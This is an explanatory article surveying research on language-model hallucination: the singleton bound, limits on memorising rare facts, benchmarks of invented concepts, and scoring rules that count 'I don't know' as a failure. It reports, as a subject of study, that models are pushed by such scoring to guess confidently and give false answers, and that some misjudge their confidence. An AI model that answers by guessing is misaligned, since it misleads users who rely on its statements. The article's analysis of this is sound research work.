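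That model makes no mistakes about the singletons. All its errors concern people whose birthdays the text never gives, and the singletons matter only because their number indicates how many such people there are. A real network may well fail to retain a fact it has seen only once, but the theorem does not cover those errors, which would add to the ones it does cover.

The singleton rate is close to zero for facts that appear repeatedly in the training text, such as national capitals, and so is the bound. Models rarely get national capitals wrong.

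DeepSeek-V3's three dates seem to fit the theory, since a model that spreads its probability over many dates will usually give a different one each time. But Theorem 3 does not strictly apply to them. The researchers used the DeepSeek app, whose model has been through post-training, and they don't know how often Kalai's birthday appeared in its training text, if at all. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which would break its calibration. Kalai and colleagues welcome this, writing that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Their theorem explains why a pretrained model would tend to supply dates. They separately argue that this tendency survives in finished assistants because most tests reward guessing.

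### Invented references and miscounted letters

The singleton bound grew out of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved a similar result for models that generate text without a question and have no option to abstain. The paper's example of an arbitrary fact is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. If half of such posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model will make up about half of the posts of this kind that it generates. Calibration does not create this pressure towards error on facts that follow a rule, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523.

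Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. References are arbitrary too, since nobody can work out an article's title from general principles. But authors list their publications on their own websites and CVs, indexes copy them, and other authors cite them. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training text, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and in 2023 some American lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that a chatbot had made up.

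This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, and a minimum near zero is compatible with any error rate. But it does mean missing facts can't be the main explanation for one of the most notorious kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues therefore turn to a second cause, which they call poor models. A database filled from the training text would return the titles exactly, but a neural network stores them less reliably, in parameters that must also encode everything else.

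Counting letters is a clearer example of a poor model. The researchers asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and some answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were as high as 6 and 7. The correct answer is 1, and the word was in the question, so no fact was missing. However, the models received tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. According to OpenAI's preprint, the two DeepSeek models probably had similar training data, which suggests that the difference in their answers came from the models themselves.

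Theorem 1 covers this cause as well. If no setting of a network's parameters would make its classifier reliable, then err_iiv is large however much text the network trains on, and so is the error rate. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end in "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it assigns the same probabilities to the next word in both. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

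For references, though, the researchers suggest only that poor representations "could be" to blame, and they do not measure how well any network stores titles. They can predict a minimum error rate by counting singletons before training, but they have no comparable way to predict which frequently repeated facts a given network will store badly.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their first paper, Kalai and Vempala warn in it that readers should not take the result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that it is, for every language model that a computer can run. Their proof uses an old mathematical technique called diagonalisation, and it works as follows:

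1. Number all the models in some list that a computer could generate, counting each stage of training as a separate model.
2. Number all possible questions in the same way.
3. Look at model 0's answer to question 0, and declare that the correct answer is something else. Do the same with model 1 and question 1, and so on.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

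The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Each question must have exactly one correct answer, and any other answer counts as a hallucination. The model can learn only from examples of questions and answers, so the proof does not apply to a model that can search a database, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. The most important assumption is that the correct answers can follow any pattern a computer could calculate, including one constructed to contradict the models.

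OpenAI's preprint gives a counterexample: a calculator connected to a fixed list of questions and answers, in a system that outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, and it can do sums that aren't on the list. Xu and colleagues would reply that any system which answers unfamiliar questions must hallucinate in some "formal world", their term for a complete assignment of correct answers to questions. That is true, but for the calculator, that world would have to be one where 3 + 8 is not 11. The proof rules out a single model that is right in every conceivable world, but chatbot users only need correct answers about this one.

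The claim about infinitely many questions is also weaker than it sounds. A model that failed on every question longer than a billion words would fail on infinitely many, and nobody would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it slightly. But they also prove that the probability of a hallucination can be brought as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the questions are likely to be. They conclude that if a model hallucinates often, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless repeats the diagonal argument and presents it as showing that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The argument does not support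 that, because it does not establish how often the questions a model gets wrong come up.

Enough data may be more than anyone could collect. Suzuki and colleagues say their theorem does not cover the case they take Kalai and Vempala to have studied, in which training data differ from the world. A corpus containing everyone's birthday would leave nothing to invent, but real corpora leave most people out. Kalai and Vempala add that in many kinds of data, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

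Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself for a model to avoid these errors. They define a model's innovation as the probability that it outputs a statement that is not in its training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that, given only the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. New statements will then almost always be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training text does not help if the model keeps producing new statements. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid these errors only by keeping to statements in its training data, which may include "I don't know".

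The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays and sandwiches, but it fails for arithmetic, grammar and anything else with a pattern to learn, because some unseen statements in those areas are much more likely to be true than others. Language models are useful largely because they can produce such statements. Developers who prevented a model from saying anything absent from its training text would lose these along with the invented birthdays, so they need to make it abstain when there is no pattern to learn from and still answer when there is.

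### Singletons in the laboratory

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which are even simpler than trigram models because they predict each item from only the one before it. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 of its own. The researchers counted a generated record as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true records.

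As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This doesn't violate the theoretical minimum, because the formula subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns used the formula only as a guide to the direction of the effect.

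Miao and Kearns then kept the singletons fixed and deliberately made the models less calibrated by giving extra weight to a few training examples. If the theory is right, this should allow fewer hallucinations. In some of the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the examples halved the hallucination rate. They suggest that the extra weight concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, leaving less for uncertain cases where true and false statements look alike.

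The researchers repeated the experiment with four small transformers, further trained on 10,000 invented biographies. When training T5-small, a Google model, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40 per cent. The model's accuracy in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have continued to improve slowly.

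The method worked much less well in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Late repetition increased their hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts unprompted. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in 2026, and Kalai and colleagues cite it as largely confirming their theory. The results confirm that singletons and calibration affect the hallucination rate in the predicted directions in the bigram models and, less consistently, in the transformers. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the transformers learned the biographies in a later round of training, whereas the theory describes pretraining.

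## How often a fact appears in the training text, and whether the model gets it right

Miao and Kearns could decide how often each fact appeared because they assembled the training data themselves, but their models were tiny. For a large model, researchers have to search the training corpus and count how often each fact appears. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for models with up to 176 billion parameters in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). The "long tail" is the huge number of facts that each appear in only a few documents.

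### Counting documents about Dante and Florence

A search for one exact sentence would miss most statements of a fact, because there are countless ways to write that Dante was born in Florence. Kandpal and colleagues instead counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer:

1. They ran a program called an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text. It matches each name to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
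2. They ran the same program on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions, to find the main name in each question and in its answer.
3. For each question, they counted the documents containing both names.

The count is rough, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers read 300 of the documents they had counted for TriviaQA. A third of them had enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent had something relevant.

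In every family of models, accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents in the training text. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size, and on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

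Questions about obscure subjects were not harder in themselves. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, and so did the models when the researchers put the right Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt. The models did badly on these questions only when they had to supply the fact from their parameters.

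To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions with few, because the first model had also done badly on those.

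This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, though the experiment was not perfectly controlled. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of C4, so the second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall.

### What changed as models grew

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions as well as people do. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line gave one quadrillion parameters according to the paper's introduction, but one quintillion according to its detailed section. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B. The researchers did not expect more text to help much either, because the five corpora they examined covered the same facts in very similar proportions.

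Later models have improved on rare facts without growing nearly that much. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure questions with several documented answers. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion parameters, gave none of the documented answers for 81 per cent of the questions. The largest, with 397 billion, gave none for 8.5 per cent, though it gave a complete set for only 32 per cent.

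The effect of frequency has not gone away, however. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked about 8,900 references against online databases. They scored each one from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. They had no access to the training corpora, so they used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a substitute for its frequency. For 16 models with published sizes, this formula fitted best:

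score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. For a topic with a million works, the formula gives a score of 0.25 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for a 405-billion-parameter one. With a hundred works, the scores fall to 0.05 and 0.40. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in the scores, so they also depend a good deal on other things, such as how developers chose the training data.

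Kalai and colleagues suspected that models invent references because they store titles badly, but had not measured this. Smith and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less famous papers. Some small models produced little more than templates. For example, Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. The best model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

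A model may give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. To tell these cases apart, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the right answer. They then asked ordinary questions about each fact in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

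GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them. When they wrote out their reasoning first, this fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed fifth. It could recall 63 per cent of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 85 per cent of those from the most-viewed.

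For facts like these, the main problem in large models has shifted from storage to recall. But developers are likely to include even obscure Wikipedia articles in a corpus, and perhaps to favour them, so the result is weak evidence about a birthday that appears once, in a local obituary. Smaller models still fail to store many facts from Wikipedia. Google's Gemma 3 had not stored 85 per cent of those tested at 1 billion parameters, or 23 per cent at 27 billion.

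### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings. A random string follows no rule, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have memorised part of it. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits of information per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model's probabilities make it possible to encode a string in 400 bits, for instance, the model has stored the other 304. The researchers added up the stored bits over all the strings and trained on larger and larger sets until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

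They compare this capacity with the amount of text that developers now use, citing a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per token of training text. Storing a birthday, one of 365 possible days, takes about 8.5 bits, so the model would have room for one birthday per 4,400 tokens if it stored nothing else.

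The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with 20 million parameters or fewer, and other methods give lower values. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), earlier research with made-up facts found about 2 bits. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), a similar test with random labels gave about 0.8, at which rate the same model would hold 0.8 gigabytes. By any of these estimates, the model is far too small to store the corpus word for word.

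Training text is very repetitive, so a model does not need to store it word for word. Rules of grammar apply to every sentence, and a fact that appears 10,000 times needs storing only once. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised small collections. Once a collection exceeded their capacity, the models retained less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. With enough text, they correctly completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never processed. The researchers had carefully removed duplicates, so these results describe text that appears only once.

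Training favours common facts because it adds a penalty to the total each time a fact appears. A fact that appears 10,000 times contributes 10,000 penalties, while a fact that appears once contributes one. If the network has no room for both, storing the common one reduces the total much more.

Smith and colleagues offer a more detailed account, in which each fact corresponds to a direction in the space of a network's activations. A network has to represent more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a network with four times as many dimensions has about half the interference. A common fact has a strong enough signal to stand out even in a small network, whereas a rare fact needs a larger network to stand out. They describe this account as motivation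 for their formula. Their data fit it, but other accounts might fit equally well.

### How a common fact displaces a rare one

A model may lack the space to store the right answer, but that would not explain why it gives a particular wrong one. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, trace many such errors to an imbalance in how often true facts appear in the training text. In their example, a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model could learn which colour goes with which brand, or it could ignore the brand and learn only that "red" usually follows "shoes are".

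The training penalty only weakly discourages the shortcut. If the model ignores the brand, it gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001. The penalty is then about 0.001 on each Brand A sentence and 6.9 on the single Brand B sentence, an average of 0.008. Learning the difference between the brands would therefore reduce the average penalty by at most 0.008. If the two sentences were equally common, the average penalty for ignoring the brand would be 0.69, nearly 90 times as much.

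When asked about Brand B, the shortcut model will answer "red" 99.9 per cent of the time, although every sentence in the corpus was true. Semantic entropy would not detect this error because it is so consistent. This kind of displacement could therefore explain some of the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found but could not account for.

To counteract the imbalance, Liu and colleagues collected the wrong answers that a model gave most often to each kind of question. They then trained the model to make these answers less probable and the correct ones more probable. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, Qwen3-4B at first answered 13 per cent of questions correctly. Training on the correct answers alone raised this to 30 per cent, and training that also made the common wrong answers less probable raised it to 38 per cent. This suggests that the common wrong answers had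 been keeping the model from giving correct ones. However, the researchers appear to have trained and tested on the same questions, so the gains may not carry over to new ones. They also inferred which facts were common from the model's answers instead of counting them in a corpus.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has stored a fact. They asked, "What is Yungay the capital of?" The correct answer, Yungay Province in Peru, came 29th on the model's list, with a probability of about 6 in 10³³. They interpret this as a latent memory of the answer. But a model could also build "Yungay Province" from the word "Yungay" in the question, and with a probability that low it would practically never give the answer.

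A familiar association can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the model can recall both of the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, with Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the choices. The answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to answer "Einstein".

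They wrote 2,925 questions like this about pairs of similar scientists, and also asked separately about the two facts needed to answer each one. Error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, got both facts right for 76 per cent of the questions, but chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

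Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, the opposite of what would happen if models simply favoured fame. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut lies in specific associations, such as between a person and a prize or a university. They did not measure how often these associations occur in training text, so imbalance in the corpus is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for these errors.

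### Concepts that nobody has written about

Rare facts are hard to study at scale because researchers need a verified answer for each one, and good sources are scarce. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking models about things that don't exist. Any information a model provides about such a thing must be false, so researchers don't have to look up the answer.

They generated plausible names by recombining real ones. For example, they merged "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events and titles, they joined common patterns to less common phrases, as in the non-existent conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, leaving 62,411 names.

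For each name, they asked whether the thing exists, what it means or refers to, and when and where it originated. Another language model judged whether each answer counted as an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that did not. These are the rates for some of the models, on smaller samples of names:

| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Events and titles: does it exist? | Events and titles: what is it? |
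|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 4% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 14% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 9% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |

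The wording of the question made a large difference. GPT-OSS 20B almost never confirmed that an invented term existed, but when asked what such a term meant, it gave an explanation 41 per cent of the time. Asking what a term means implies that it exists, and models often answered as if it did.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51 per cent of the invented terms, twice the rate of Llama 3.1 8B. Training in a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47 per cent of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90 per cent for the original. SaulLM, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90 per cent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 per cent for the original.

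Jung and Gonen checked whether invented names are a fair substitute for rare ones by comparing them with real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the same corpus. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common concepts. So a model that tends to abstain on invented concepts also tends to abstain on rare ones. But the benchmark cannot measure how often a model is wrong about rare concepts, because the model may know something true about them.

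A low rate also calls for some caution. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B had low rates but also abstained relatively often on common, real concepts. In a sample of 64 abstentions, 17 per cent contained a false statement about something else. Jung and Gonen tested the models without web access, and note that chatbots that search the web abstain more often on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing.

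### Rare facts and new discoveries

A high singleton rate raises the minimum rate of error, but Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that singletons may also have a benefit. A scientific discovery is a true statement that the training text does not contain, so a model can make one only by going beyond that text, which is also how it invents facts. Kalai and Vempala's theory leaves almost no room for discovery, because it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true.

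Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Among the candidates a model generates, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the model will produce about one falsehood for each discovery, and if the chance is 10 per cent, it will produce about nine.

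The researchers tested the theory by giving two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, further training in materials science, where the task was to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The researchers varied the share of singletons, examples whose combination of chemical elements occurred only once, from 0 to 100 per cent, while keeping the number of examples the same. The models found more of the new formulas as the share of singletons rose. The same happened in a second task, proposing changes to DNA sequences. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the older copy of the database, both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the share of singletons.

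A training set with more singletons usually also has more variety, which could be the real cause of the increase in discoveries. The researchers tested this with training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and discoveries still increased with the share of singletons. With no singletons, each combination had two examples, but with 40 per cent singletons, 4,000 combinations had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. Those 1,000 combinations might account for some of the increase, so the test does not settle the question.

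The study has other limits. The models learned these examples long after pretraining, and the benefit of singletons disappeared when the second stage of training went through its data three or five times. A "discovery" meant reproducing a result that scientists had already recorded, so a new material that met the requirements counted as a failure. Even so, removing rare facts from a corpus just to lower the hallucination rate would be unwise, since that might also make a model less useful for research.

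### Falsehoods that people write

Some false answers repeat mistakes that people have already written down. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. A model trained on text from the web may well repeat the myth that they get arthritis.

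Larger models did better on most tests of the time but were generally less truthful on TruthfulQA. This makes sense if the models were copying their training text, because a larger model predicts that text more accurately, including the myths in it. If 900 pages repeat a myth and 100 correct it, a calibrated model will give the myth 90 per cent of the probability. The document counts in Kandpal and colleagues' study do not separate true statements from false ones, since a page that gets Dante's birthplace wrong may still mention both Dante and Florence. Developers can now use post-training to discourage models from repeating well-known myths.

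Removing false statements from the corpus would reduce this kind of error, but it would be very difficult across trillions of tokens. Deleting whole documents would also remove true facts, some of which might appear nowhere else. More importantly, the other causes would remain. The singleton bound applies even to a corpus with no falsehoods, and the sentences about Brand A and Brand B were both true. Gemma 3 did not copy its explanations of the invented terms from human errors either, since the terms appeared nowhere in the corpus that Jung and Gonen searched.

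## How tests that reward guessing sustain hallucination

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. One of them asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two of OpenAI's small models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
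| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Developers usually compare models by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three and a half times as many false answers. GPT-5-mini is the better choice for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

Pretraining pushes a model towards inventing facts that its training text lacks, but post-training could in principle teach it to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has only partly worked because developers judge their models by test scores that count "I don't know" as a failure.

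### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 of a point on average, compared with zero for "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never gives the highest expected score on any question with a limited number of possible answers, at least one of which would earn the point. However uncertain the model is, at least one of those answers must have some chance of being right.

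Teachers who want to discourage guessing take points off for wrong answers. This table gives the average score for answering with different chances of being right:

| Response | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a 10% chance of being right | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| Answer with a 60% chance | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Answer with an 80% chance | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
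| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and an error costs *L* points. The average score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, or

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model must be for answering to raise its expected score. With no penalty, this threshold is zero, so guessing is always better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to 50 per cent, a penalty of 3 to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 to 90 per cent. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when its chance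 of being right is above 75 per cent.

A very small penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. GPT-5-mini ranks above o4-mini on SimpleQA once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 of a point per wrong answer, because o4-mini gives 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions but fewer than 5 more right ones.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but do not quantify the differences.

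### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

Tests that penalise errors have existed for years, but they have little influence if developers use other tests to choose their models. In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined four widely used leaderboards and the ten benchmarks behind them. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, following instructions and conversations with real users. Nine of the ten gave no credit, or almost none, for declining to answer.

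The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know." Under the grading instructions, a fair answer with some problems, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6 points. A poor answer that does not help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a grader could easily put "I don't know" in that group.

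These benchmarks can affect a model even if its developer never trains it on them. Developers try many versions of their training data, network designs and training methods, and keep those that score well. A new method that makes a model abstain more often will usually lower its accuracy score, which gives the developer a reason to drop the method.

### Answering twice

To see how large this effect is, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing false answers on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice and compares its answers. If they agree, it gives the first. Otherwise, it abstains.

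The method greatly reduced wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models. The paper reports each model's accuracy and its average score with a penalty of 1. Since that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the share of wrong answers follows by subtraction:

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
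|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave about a third as many false answers with the method as without it, but its score would have dropped by ten points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. The last column shows how large the penalty for a false answer must be to make the method worthwhile. For Gemini, it must be above about half a point.

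The researchers then repeated the test with an "open rubric", in which each question states how the test will score the answer. One version said that only correct answers would earn credit and told the model to make its best guess. Others offered partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. With the rule stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73 with no penalty, and its score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 with a penalty of 1.

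With a penalty of zero, abstaining could not have helped, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. A developer could do the same under ordinary scoring, and it would probably raise accuracy there too, so this result is not evidence that stating the rule makes abstention good for accuracy. The experiment does show that a system that adapts to a stated rule can do well under any such rule, so its developer no longer has to choose between a high accuracy score and fewer false answers.

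Stating the rule also changed how the models behaved without the method. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37 to 46 per cent when the question included an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini's rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent.

GPT-5-mini got 43 per cent of its answers right when it was free to abstain. Without that option, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9 per cent on the extra guesses. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, yet ordinary scoring counted every abstention as a failure.

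The four larger models adjusted less well. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 their average scores without the method were below zero, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. These models either estimated their chances badly or did not use their estimates well.

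Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness of open rubrics. Chatbot users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. A model might learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty but keep guessing when a user just asks for someone's birthday. The experiment involved no training, so it cannot show whether caution learned from open rubrics would carry over to ordinary conversation.

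### How a model can be right 79 per cent of the time and hallucinate 57 per cent of the time

Some newer tests do count errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, introduced one in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company replaced it with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, corrected some others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

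The models answer without web search or other tools. A language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Artificial Analysis publishes three main figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore uses a penalty of 1, and runs from −100 to 100.
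- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

"Hallucination rate" here means how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This definition leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate differs from the share of all answers that are false, which is what many readers will take the term to mean.

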